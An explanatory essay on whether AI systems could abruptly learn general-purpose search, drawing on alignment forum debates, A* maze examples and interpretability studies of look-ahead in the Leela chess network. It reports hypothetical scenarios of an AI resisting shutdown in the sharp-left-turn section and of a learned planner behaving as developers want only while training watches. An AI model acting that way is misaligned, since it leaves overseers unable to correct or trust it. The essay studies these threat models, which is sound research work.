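# Could an AI system learn general-purpose search suddenly? The argument and the evidence on abrupt capability gains

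## What is general-purpose search, and what counts as learning it suddenly?

General-purpose search is a process that takes any problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, argue that a neural network could acquire such a process abruptly during training. The network's abilities would then jump in many fields at once, since planning is useful in nearly all of them. These researchers compare this to "grokking", in which a small network suddenly starts to get unseen examples right long after it has fitted its training examples.

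Much of the disagreement over this claim comes from people meaning different things by "search" and "suddenly". Defining both words requires some vocabulary from machine learning.

### Training a network

A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, it is roughly a penalty for giving low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a program works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. Lecturers at the University of British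 Columbia describe this method and its variants as by far the most common way to optimize in machine learning.

In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. This doesn't require a list of correct answers. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one moment in its training, and researchers can test a series of checkpoints to find out when the network learned a skill.

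Gradient descent searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, but the developers' software runs that search. The claim about sudden jumps concerns a search that the network itself runs when it is given a problem. Developers don't write this search into the network. It appears only if training finds parameter settings that carry it out.

### Two senses of "search"

The definition at the head of this section comes from *What's General-Purpose Search*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022). His example is a man named Benito, whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype office, housing 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and moderating online debates. Benito did these things decently even though he did most of them only once, so he can't have planned each one with a separate practised routine.

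Wentworth's definition specifies the inputs and outputs of general-purpose search but not its inner workings. It covers only planning; gathering information, building a model of the world and carrying out the plan are separate skills. The search has to solve a broad range of realistic problems, but not every problem, which would be computationally infeasible.

What matters most to him is that such a process is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery can be used for a different goal. This also helps within a single problem. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, a planner can first use the same process to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

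Many people use "search" more narrowly, to mean producing many candidate plans, evaluating each and keeping the best, which forum writers call "babble and prune". Wentworth thinks this is a poor description of how people plan. Someone fitting a grocery trip into a busy day looks for a free slot in the calendar, because time is the tight constraint, and then picks whichever shop is near, without imagining a thousand complete trips. One reader, Leon Lang, objected that finding something that meets a constraint must still involve running through options somewhere. Wentworth replied that this does no harm once the problem is small. The arithmetic supports him, since ten choices with ten options each make ten billion complete plans, but only a hundred options to check if the choices can be settled one at a time.

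Oliver Sourbut makes a different complaint in the same discussion, that the definition is too broad. The standard formula for fitting a straight line to data meets it, because the formula returns the best answer to any problem of that type, but it never weighs alternatives. Sourbut would not call this search, and would keep the word for processes that propose something and then judge the proposal. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher who looks inside a network for a list of scored candidates could find none even if the network is a planner of Wentworth's kind, while a researcher who only watches behaviour could mistake a good formula for search. *Searching for Search*, a forum post on what to look for inside networks, concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

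Engineers also use "search" in another sense. A 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the term to methods such as best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the best, and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chain of thought is much closer to what the alignment researchers mean, because the network itself determines what to try next, whereas in best-of-N a program wrapped around the network does the searching.

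The argument about sudden jumps concerns search in the wide sense, because only machinery that accepts new goals could improve performance across many fields. A habit of comparing candidate moves in one game would help only with that game.

### A maze solved by A*

The standard algorithm A* (pronounced "A-star") is an example of retargetable machinery. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced it as a way to find the shortest route through a network of points. The paper illustrates it with a road map, but a small maze works just as well.

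Suppose the maze has five junctions, with positions in metres: S at (0, 0), A at (4, 3), B at (0, −6), C at (4, 0) and G at (8, 0). Straight corridors run from S to A (5 metres), S to B (6), S to C (4) and B to G (10). A winding corridor of 7 metres joins A to G. C is a dead end, with a wall between it and G. The task is to get from S to G.

A* keeps a list of "open" junctions, those it has reached but not yet explored from. For each one it computes f = g + h, where g is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to that junction, and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It always explores the open junction with the smallest f, and stops when that junction is the goal. In this example, h is the straight-line distance to G, ignoring the walls.

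| Step | Junction explored | Open junctions afterwards, with f = g + h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | C: 4 + 4 = 8; A: 5 + 5 = 10; B: 6 + 10 = 16 |
| 2 | C (dead end) | A: 10; B: 16 |
| 3 | A | G: 12 + 0 = 12; B: 16 |
| 4 | G (goal) | Stop: the route is S–A–G, 12 metres |

The estimate h is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives a good action or narrows the options without working out all the consequences. It was misleading once, at C, and A* wasted a step as a result. It also saved a step, because even a straight path onward from B would have made the whole route 16 metres long, so A* never explored from there.

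Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always finds a shortest route if h never overestimates the remaining distance. Until the procedure stops, some junction on the shortest route is still open, and its f cannot exceed that route's true length. A* will therefore pick this junction before it accepts any longer route to the goal. The proof holds even if h is zero everywhere, but then A* must also explore B, which is only one extra junction in this maze but could be thousands on a real road map.

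If the task changes to finding a route from C to B, the maze and the procedure stay the same, but h now measures the straight-line distance to B. A* explores C, then S, and then compares B (10 + 0 = 10) with A (9 + 9.8 = 18.8). It chooses B and stops, with a route of 10 metres. A memorized route from S through A to G doesn't help here. Five junctions give 20 ordered pairs of start and goal, so a system that relied on memory would need 20 stored routes, and for a maze of a hundred junctions it would need 9,900. One blocked corridor would make every stored route that used it unusable, whereas A*, given the corrected map, would find another route.

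### Where heuristics come from

A* is retargetable within a maze, but it falls far short of Benito, because someone had to give it the map and think of using straight-line distance as the heuristic. If a clever person must devise a new heuristic for every new kind of problem, it is hard to see how search could be general.

One way to find a heuristic is problem relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using that solution as a guide to the real problem. Ignoring the walls of the maze is a relaxation. Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, argued that people find many of their heuristics this way and outlined a mechanical method for doing it. One of his examples is the sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board. If the tiles could move over one another, each could go directly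 to its goal position. The sum of those distances is a good estimate of the number of moves the real puzzle needs, and it never exceeds that number.

The slides for Stanford CS221's *Search* define a relaxed problem as one in which no step costs more than in the original. Moving through a wall, for example, has infinite cost, and removing the wall makes that cost finite. The lowest-cost solution to the relaxed problem therefore never costs more than the lowest-cost solution to the original, so its cost is a safe estimate, as A* requires.

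Choosing which constraints to drop still takes skill, because dropping too many makes the estimate nearly useless and dropping too few leaves the relaxed problem as hard as the original. Pearl pointed out that some relaxations make the problem harder. Allowing extra jumps in the tile puzzle, for example, adds moves to consider at every turn. The Stanford CS221 slides treat designing heuristics as something that takes careful thought about the particular problem. Relaxation shows that general methods for producing heuristics exist, as Wentworth says, but it doesn't show that a network that had learned to search could also identify which constraints to ignore in an unfamiliar field.

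Wentworth also answers that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with almost any pair of towns on a road map, and checking the calendar first helps a person who is short of time plan either a meeting or a holiday. A commenter on his earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, disputed this using the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish searches, and in principle it could be given a new goal, such as holding as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But its speed comes from heuristics for judging who is winning, and its stored endgame results would be worthless for the new goal. So a search process can be retargetable even if much of the system's competence is specific to the old goal. How far a newly learned search would carry over to other fields depends a good deal on whether its heuristics are tied more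 to the environment or to the goal.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

Wentworth raises the possibility of "rapid general capability gain" if a system groks general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general-purpose heuristics. But "rapid" needs a baseline for comparison.

Learning search suddenly can mean that the skill is absent for most of a training run and then develops over a small fraction of it. The comparison with grokking suggests this meaning. Evidence for or against such a change comes from checkpoints saved during the run, which must be close together because any rise between two widely spaced checkpoints will look like a leap. Small networks are convenient for this because researchers can train them many times and save them every few steps.

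"Sudden" can also describe the difference between a smaller model and a larger one. The evidence comes from families of models built in much the same way at different sizes, where each model is a separate network measured at the end of its own training. Researchers call an ability emergent when the smaller models perform near chance and the larger ones perform well above it.

Another kind of change is the change from one public release to the next, which is the only kind most people see. The evidence for it is benchmark results and indexes of overall capability, arranged by date. This evidence is the hardest to interpret, because a new release may differ from the last in its size, data, training methods and surrounding tools, and in how long the developer waited to release it.

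A capability can jump in one of these senses without jumping in another. Suppose a large network gradually learns to solve mazes between steps 30,000 and 50,000 of its training, and a small one would do the same between steps 80,000 and 100,000. If both runs stop at step 60,000, the large model can solve mazes and the small one can't. That looks abrupt on a graph of ability against model size, though neither network learned abruptly. Conversely, if every model a company has released made the same leap early in its training, comparing the releases won't reveal it.

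### Jumps inside the network and jumps in its scores

An internal jump is a rapid change in the algorithm a network runs, whether or not its performance shows it. A visible jump is a rapid change in measured performance.

A network that has memorized all 20 routes through the five-junction maze might switch, over a short stretch of training, to something like A*. Its score on those routes would stay perfect, so only a test on a new maze could reveal the change. Even that might not reveal it if the network's heuristics were still so poor that it ran out of computation before reaching the goal. The change would be far more obvious if the network had learned the heuristics first, which is presumably why Wentworth singles out that case.

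Scores can also jump while the network changes gradually. If a ten-step plan earns credit only when every step is right, a network that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will succeed on about 11 per cent of plans. At 95 per cent per step, it will succeed on about 60 per cent. Even grokking may be less abrupt inside the network than it looks from outside. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov cited work in which training slowly selected a general algorithm over memorized answers.

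To detect an internal jump, researchers have to examine the network's computations at successive checkpoints during training, or at least test each checkpoint on problems that can't be solved from memory. Benchmark scores from finished models can show a visible jump between model sizes or releases, but not when the change happened within a training run. Scores could also rise smoothly from one model to the next even if every model changed abruptly inside during its training.

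## How does the argument for a sudden jump go?

The idea that a network might grok search began as an aside. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, August 2022) argued that training seldom favours search, because search takes computation and memory that a network could use for better heuristics. Much of the discussion underneath was about what "search" meant. One reply defended the wide definition as the one that matters for several larger questions, including "the possibility of an ML system suddenly grokking 'general search'" and rapidly becoming more capable. The reply was apparently by John Wentworth, since the definition it defends comes from an earlier comment answering a question about a phrase of his, and is almost word for word the one in the post on general-purpose search that he published that month.

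The reply mentions the possibility without arguing for it. Readers have to piece together the full argument from other writers, who were mostly trying to explain something else.

### The sharp left turn

Earlier in 2022, Nate Soares had described a broader scenario, called the sharp left turn, in *A central AI alignment problem*. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* defines it as a scenario in which an AI system's capabilities generalize across many domains as it trains, but the alignment properties that held at earlier stages fail to generalize with them. Soares guesses that some team's system will start to cope well with situations far outside its training. He guesses it will also master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats, and threaten the whole world more or less on its own.

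His explanation is that good capabilities form something like an "attractor well". Training on many different tasks pulls a system towards the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about adding up bags of apples. But the lessons don't determine what the system should aim for, and nothing pulls its goals towards the developers' goals with similar strength.

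Soares imagines a team called OpenMind that trains a system in video games to pursue objectives described in English and to let certain characters remove it from the game. After the turn, the training that corrected its reasoning errors still works in new settings, but the training to accept shutdown fails because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

Soares says he is summarizing this position here, not arguing for it. He relies on the example of human evolution, which Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls a bad analogy for AI training. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* contrasts Soares's view with the opposite one, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. Soares says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp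 left turn. He doesn't specify the thresholds.

The scenario combines several claims, not all of which require a sudden jump. The core claims are that capabilities will spread to many domains without training for each, that alignment methods that used to work will stop working, and that people will fail to intervene, either because they don't notice the problem or because they can't solve it in time. Two optional claims are that capabilities in different domains will rise together and that they will do so in a discrete transition. Both make the scenario more dangerous, but capabilities could also outgrow alignment over several years, one domain after another.

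Soares's attractor well is a much stronger reason to expect broad capabilities than to expect rapid gains, since a system could slide into the well slowly. Rapid gains also don't have to come from an AI system that redesigns itself. Soares points out that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds.

### How a planner could replace a memorized policy

Grokking might explain why the jump would be fast. The argument usually starts with a network trained by reinforcement learning in a complicated but orderly environment. The network has memorized a nearly perfect policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, so further training can hardly raise its reward. But developers often add a small penalty for complexity, a form of regularization, so training still favours changes that simplify the network without losing reward.

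Now suppose that a planning circuit appears. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, and this one picks out regularities in the environment and uses them to plan. At first its plans match the memorized actions only in a few straightforward situations. The network can still become simpler by using the planner in those situations and dropping the actions it had memorized for them, as long as

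complexity of the memorized actions > complexity of the planner + complexity of specifying when to use it.

Suppose each memorized action adds one unit of complexity, the planner adds 500, and specifying when to use it adds 50. If the planner matches the memorized policy in 300 situations, switching to it makes the network more complex by 250 units. If it matches in 2,000, the network becomes simpler by 1,450 units. The same trade-off applies to storing routes through a maze instead of using A*. A list of 20 routes may take less room than the algorithm, but a list of 9,900 probably takes more.

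Once the planner is in place, using it in more situations doesn't require another 500 units. Switching another hundred situations from the memorized policy to the planner is worthwhile if it saves more units than are needed to specify those situations and make any necessary improvements to the planner. A better planner matches the policy in more situations and replaces it there too, until little of the memorized policy remains.

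The network now contains a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which runs its own search towards some objective. That objective need not be the developers'. Training selected the planner only because its plans matched good actions in the training situations, and many objectives could produce those actions there but different actions elsewhere.

The final step depends on whether the planner has capacity to spare for anything but its task. It would have little if it were only slightly better than whatever it replaced, but more if the network already held skills and knowledge that a planner could put to much better use, a condition known as a capability overhang. With that capacity, the planner might work out how training selects among circuits, and act as the developers want for as long as that selection lasts. In the most worrying version, all this happens within one obscure subtask of a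 large model, and the developers release a product that shows no sign of general intelligence.

The story also doesn't explain how gradient descent would build the planner, because it assumes that the circuit simply appears. Gradient descent follows a path only if the early steps lower the loss. But a planner that handles fewer than 550 situations makes the network more complex, and half a planner may handle none at all. Someone who expects a sudden jump can cite this as support, because if partial planners don't lower the loss, little will change until a complete one exists. But it could also mean that training never produces a planner.

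Even a complete planner takes over one group of situations at a time, and this could be slow. As with the network that had memorized its maze, the gain would show up only in tests on unfamiliar situations.

An obvious precaution would be to stop training before the network has memorized so much. People who take the argument seriously answer that a large model may be grokking many things at once during ordinary training, long before that point. Others doubt that grokking experiments resemble the training of large language models closely enough to explain how a sudden jump would happen.

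### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, expects a jump for a different reason. He thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that a system that has it is far more capable and works in a different way. His definition of general intelligence is close to general-purpose search, but he stresses that the planner must be able to use any concept in the system's model of the world, including newly formed ones.

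His main example of a binary property is Turing-completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. General-purpose programming languages are Turing-complete, but a pocket calculator isn't, however fast it runs.

Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in a similar way, because people can form a concept of any mathematical object and can group details into larger units. For example, they can treat a long sequence of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. Some systems are too complex for a person's working memory, but he considers this a limit of quantity that pen and paper can ease.

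Ruthenis argued that the language models of 2023 probably lacked this universality. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 could work out 3 + vulpnftj, although it had almost certainly never seen that variable before. He took this as a sign that the model had a ready-made routine for algebra with a blank for the variable's name. A model with a vast number of such routines could look general even if it couldn't create new ones. He gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a less than 2 per cent chance of already being a weak general intelligence. He described the step from such a model to a mature general intelligence as "the theorized most extreme instance of grokking", in which gradient descent builds the machinery piece by piece and capabilities rise sharply once it is complete.

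Ruthenis concedes that the internal jump may come slightly before the visible one. When the general component first forms, it may have little computation available, heuristics may override most of its outputs, and the rest of the system may not yet make good use of it. He notes that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size. He expects the delay to help little in practice, because a system in this state would still behave mostly like its predecessors. If the network were already much larger than general intelligence requires, there might be hardly any delay, and the whole change could take a few steps of a single training run.

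This concession makes the theory hard to test from outside, because a weak general component would produce smooth benchmark scores. It also weakens the case that a binary property would bring a sudden gain in performance. How fast performance rises depends on how quickly the component gains computation and influence over the rest of the system. The comparison with Turing-completeness has no bearing on how quickly that happens.

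The commenter cfoster0 raised a more basic objection. The threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low, and there is no useful threshold above it. A computer with only one type of instruction can be Turing-complete, and so is Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Being Turing-complete doesn't make these systems good at anything, because someone still has to find useful programs for them to run. Thinking may be similar. If so, neural networks may have crossed the threshold decades ago, perhaps as early as 1995, and all progress since then has come from accumulating better concepts and heuristics.

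cfoster0 thinks the gap between humans and other animals also comes from accumulation, which language and culture made possible. He also cites AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of the world. Planning this general hasn't brought correspondingly large gains, even in approximate forms that can run on a real computer.

Ruthenis replied that general intelligence needs both Turing-completeness and a planner that can use a new concept without practising with it first. Suppose a person forgets everything about noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win easily. A person can see from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable, before imagining a single game. He thinks animals learn what a new thing is and what to do about it at the same time, by encountering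 it. He would also expect people to come across animals whose successes they could never explain if general intelligence did not exist. cfoster0 answered that animals form abstractions too, and that people came to understand the world through generations of accumulated work.

Ruthenis argued against a low threshold. He said that if a simple general algorithm had been useful on the small networks of 1995, programmers would have discovered it and used it everywhere, from calculators to image recognition. He thinks the algorithm becomes useful only once a system has a complicated model of the world and many heuristics. cfoster0 replied that an algorithm can be simple and general without being efficient, so its absence from everyday software proves little. They did not agree, and Ruthenis suggested that they might need mathematical models and experiments to make progress.

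Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but still didn't expect a jump. Heuristics might grow steadily more general until the system counted as universal, with no sudden change in what it could do. Ruthenis answered that a universal system could build new concepts from earlier ones without waiting for training or experiment, so each advance would help it make the next. The commenter pointed to feedback loops that don't depend on universality, such as AI systems helping researchers build better AI systems, and saw no reason why the new loop should be much stronger. The commenter also noted that such a loop would suddenly change the rate of improvement, not directly the level of ability, so progress could speed up sharply without a leap between one checkpoint and the next.

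A third comment contains a simple mathematical model of a threshold that comes with plenty of warning. The series a + ar + ar² + … sums to a/(1 − r) when r lies between 0 and 1. It can be applied to a system that starts with a ideas, each of which leads, on average, to r more. The total is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9. At r = 1 the total grows without limit. This threshold is sharp, but anyone measuring the totals as r increased would see them climb steeply before r reached 1.

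These exchanges show that Ruthenis's case is weaker than the analogy suggests. Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited memory and time, but a planner's value depends on what it can work out with the resources it has. Those resources, and the heuristics for using them well, can improve gradually.

### The five assumptions

For a network to acquire search abruptly, improve in many fields at once and catch its developers unprepared, five things have to be true.

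1. Training produces search, and not only heuristics. Otherwise there is nothing to grok. A network could still learn individual heuristics abruptly, which would cause narrow jumps, and a large enough collection of heuristics might be very capable. Developers could also build a search program around the network, but they would know that they had done so.

2. A partial version of search earns little, so the skill arrives abruptly. If partial versions do help, gradient descent can improve them step by step, and researchers will find mediocre planners in the checkpoints before they find good ones. The network could still become a broad and dangerous planner with an objective of its own. The first claims of the sharp left turn would survive, without the discrete transition.

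3. The abruptness survives in large models. If it doesn't, small networks might grok search while large ones learned it gradually, perhaps because a large model acquires different parts of the skill at different times. Experiments on small networks could then still help to explain how search works, but they would be a poor guide to how quickly a large model would acquire it.

4. Search is the missing ingredient, so many abilities rise together. If each field also needs its own knowledge and heuristics, a network that suddenly learned to search might leap ahead at puzzles while improving slowly at biology. Experiments on grokking offer little help here, since each one usually concerns a single task. *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* keeps the two matters apart, citing grokking as evidence of abrupt gains within one domain and the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that a cognitive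 component can generalize across domains.

5. The change outpaces oversight. If developers test checkpoints often enough and stop when they find a new planner, even a large jump gives them time to study the system before it does harm. This assumption can also hold when the others fail, because a change that takes months will still outpace developers who run the right tests once a year.

Even if all five hold, they imply only a jump in capability. A sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail. If the system's alignment carried over to its new abilities, the jump could be beneficial.

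One reader compared Ruthenis's reasoning to a Jenga tower, which can collapse when a single block moves, and said that a tower of more than ten blocks would probably fall even with 90 per cent confidence in each. By the same arithmetic, five assumptions that are each 90 per cent likely have about a 59 per cent chance of all being true, or about 33 per cent if each is 80 per cent likely. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but they are not. For example, if a network already had many heuristics, a new planner would be more likely to help in many fields, and developers would be more likely to have little time to react.

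## Would training produce search rather than a collection of heuristics?

The usual reason for expecting search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019), which defined mesa-optimization. Its compression argument assumes that training favours simple algorithms, as does the story of the planner that replaces a memorized policy. A network that can work out its actions doesn't need to store them, so a search procedure amounts to a compressed policy. Hubinger and colleagues add that a network that can pick out the important features of its environment as it runs doesn't need to store those in advance either. Vendrov quotes this passage in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*.

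A maze shows how large the saving can be. One way to store a policy is a table that gives the next junction for each pair of current junction and goal, which takes n(n − 1) entries for n junctions. Another is to store A* and a map. Suppose A* takes 2,000 bytes, the map 10 bytes per junction, and each table entry one byte, or two in the largest maze.

| Junctions | Size of the table | Size of A* and the map | Work per move with the table | Most work per move with A* |
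|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 bytes | 2,050 bytes | 1 lookup | 5 junctions explored |
| 100 | 9,900 bytes | 3,000 bytes | 1 lookup | 100 junctions explored |
| 1,000 | about 2,000,000 bytes | 12,000 bytes | 1 lookup | 1,000 junctions explored |

The table grows with the square of the number of junctions, while the map grows linearly. With five junctions, the table is about a hundredth the size of A* and its map combined. With a thousand, it is more than 160 times larger. But A* needs far more computation for each move, which the compression argument leaves out.

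### A fixed budget of computation

Vendrov's objection starts from the amount of computation that search requires. The usual measure of a program's simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, however long it takes to run. By this measure, one of the simplest ways to sort a list is bogosort, which shuffles the items at random until they happen to be in order. A list of 20 items would take about 2.4 billion billion shuffles on average. Vendrov thinks short programs seem natural to people because programmers' time usually costs more than computer time.

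Developers set a network's size before training it. In Vendrov's example, a network has 50 consecutive steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within those limits. Leaving capacity unused has no benefit, so any search would have to take capacity from heuristics. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes.

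Wentworth thinks that training favours compactness for a different reason. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary without spoiling it, so it takes up more of the space that training explores. Suppose each parameter has only two possible settings. A solution that fixes 300 of them can then occur in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many ways as one that fixes 400. If training were like a random draw from the networks that do well, it would almost always find the compact solution.

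When a commenter made a similar argument, Vendrov replied that it needs extra assumptions. For example, if a network is a single square grid of numbers, its behaviour generally has no description shorter than the grid. Grids with shorter descriptions exist, but a random draw would almost never produce one. He believes that large networks generalize because gradient descent finds functions with a low norm (a measure of size), rather than functions with short descriptions.

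Wentworth also argues that search can take much less computation than trying every plan. With a general method such as problem relaxation, a network wouldn't have to store a separate set of heuristics for each kind of problem. A retargetable planner can also apply the same procedure recursively to each subproblem, so training might produce retargetable search even in a network that has only one final goal.

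The alignment researcher Rohin Shah considers retargetable search a very specific hypothesis about how intelligence works, and he finds the arguments for it fairly weak. He also points out that a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of its success would depend on the heuristics that proposed them.

A rough calculation illustrates Shah's point. If the quality of the proposed plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of a million about 4.9. A network that can always recognize the best plan would gain about 3.4 standard deviations by evaluating a hundred thousand times as many plans. One participant in the discussion thought such gains were well worth having. But better heuristics could improve every proposal by as much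 without requiring the network to evaluate more plans.

Shah also asked why gradient descent wouldn't build in heuristics for the network's goal if the network only ever pursues one. Wentworth answered that a search routine inside the network would receive a new goal with every subproblem. Shah accepted that a network could work this way and said he had mainly overlooked recursion. He still expects trained systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. If he is right, a network that suddenly learned to search would gain only as much as its existing heuristics allowed.

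### The limit on consecutive steps

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. *Searching for Search* points out that information moves only upwards through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. The layers also don't share parameters, so a network that needs the same subroutine at ten layers has to learn it ten times. This removes much of the saving from reuse that was supposed to favour search.

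This limit rules out some textbook search algorithms, but not search in Wentworth's sense. A 15-layer network that explored one junction per layer, following A*, could explore only 15 junctions. But a layer processes all positions at once, so the network could instead extend routes in every direction by one corridor per layer and find any route of up to 15 corridors. Joining partial routes is faster still. A network that holds every route of up to four corridors can join them in pairs to get every route of up to eight. Starting from single corridors, ten rounds of joining are enough for routes of 1,024 corridors. This method takes a lot of memory, though, and gradient descent would have to find it.

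Written-out reasoning raises the limit. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore take up to 50,000 consecutive steps. It also applies the same parameters to every token, so a subroutine it has learned once can run a thousand times. The size of the network then no longer fixes Vendrov's budget, because a model can do more computation on a hard problem by writing more.

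A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the tokens the model writes. Any chain of reasoning with more dependent steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the text. People can read that text, although it may not accurately describe the computation behind it. What a model can plan without writing anything down depends on what training has built into a single pass through its layers.

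### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have found planning in small networks trained on puzzles such as Sokoban, but the most thorough study of a network built for a demanding practical task concerns chess. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chooses a move in a single pass. Even without the search program, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

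The network treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so researchers can look for information about a move on the square where the piece lands. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of the network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

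They tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of the numbers a network computes on one input with those it computes on another. The other input was the same position with a small change, such as a missing piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They copied the numbers for one square in one layer from the changed position into the original, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p.

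In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (the rook's square, h4, in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching also had large effects on the changed square and the landing square of the first move, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

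Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. A single number controls this transfer. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to predict the third move's landing square. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for a similar probe on a network with random parameters.

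This is good evidence of look-ahead, but not yet of search in the narrow sense, because the study didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Daniel Filan that the network might start from a checkmate it could reach and prepare for it, or might evaluate several first moves by what could follow each. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. He also said that the effects were large where they occurred, but that some puzzles showed none.

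Jenner and his colleagues tried a few positions with two ways to force checkmate. When they interfered with one, the network still rated the position as winning, but when they interfered with both, its rating fell. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the idea on 609 puzzles, each with two lines that were about equally good. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. So the network's choice between two first moves depended on what each would allow later, which is close to what even a strict definition of search requires.

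Cruz found weaker traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The head that links the third move to the first also links later moves in the same line, apparently by recognizing the same pattern of squares at different depths. This is a modest form of the reuse that Wentworth expects, possible within one layer because a head applies the same parameters to every square. But the network relies on different heads depending on whether the line ends in checkmate. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

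None of these experiments shows that the process is retargetable. The goal was always to win, and nobody tried to make the network's look-ahead serve another aim, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. Jenner told Filan that his team had no result in which adding information to the network made it switch to a different move of the team's choosing. Chess is also unusually favourable to search, because looking ahead helps a player win and Leela was trained to reproduce the choices of a search program. In 2022, Vendrov guessed that a chess network trained in much the same way still wouldn't be searching. The evidence from Leela counts against that guess but has little bearing on his broader claim that ordinary tasks don't favour search.

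Look-ahead and heuristics also compete within Leela. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen had it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. The patching results resembled those for solved puzzles, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

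The error arose because the last layers favoured cautious play. In 68 per cent of the puzzles, the network replaced the winning move, usually a check or a capture, with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight that layer 13 gave to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72 per cent of these puzzles. They also ran the search program that supplies Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its weight on average, so the training objective would have favoured the solution. The preference for caution was probably a rule that works well in ordinary games, which the network also applied to positions where it fails.

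Ruthenis suggested that heuristics might at first override a newly formed general component. In Leela, heuristics can override look-ahead even though the network is fully trained. A small change in the balance between heuristics and look-ahead could therefore improve performance without any new skill. The improvement in Leela was limited because the network already solved most puzzles without it. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent.

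### Good answers without a general rule

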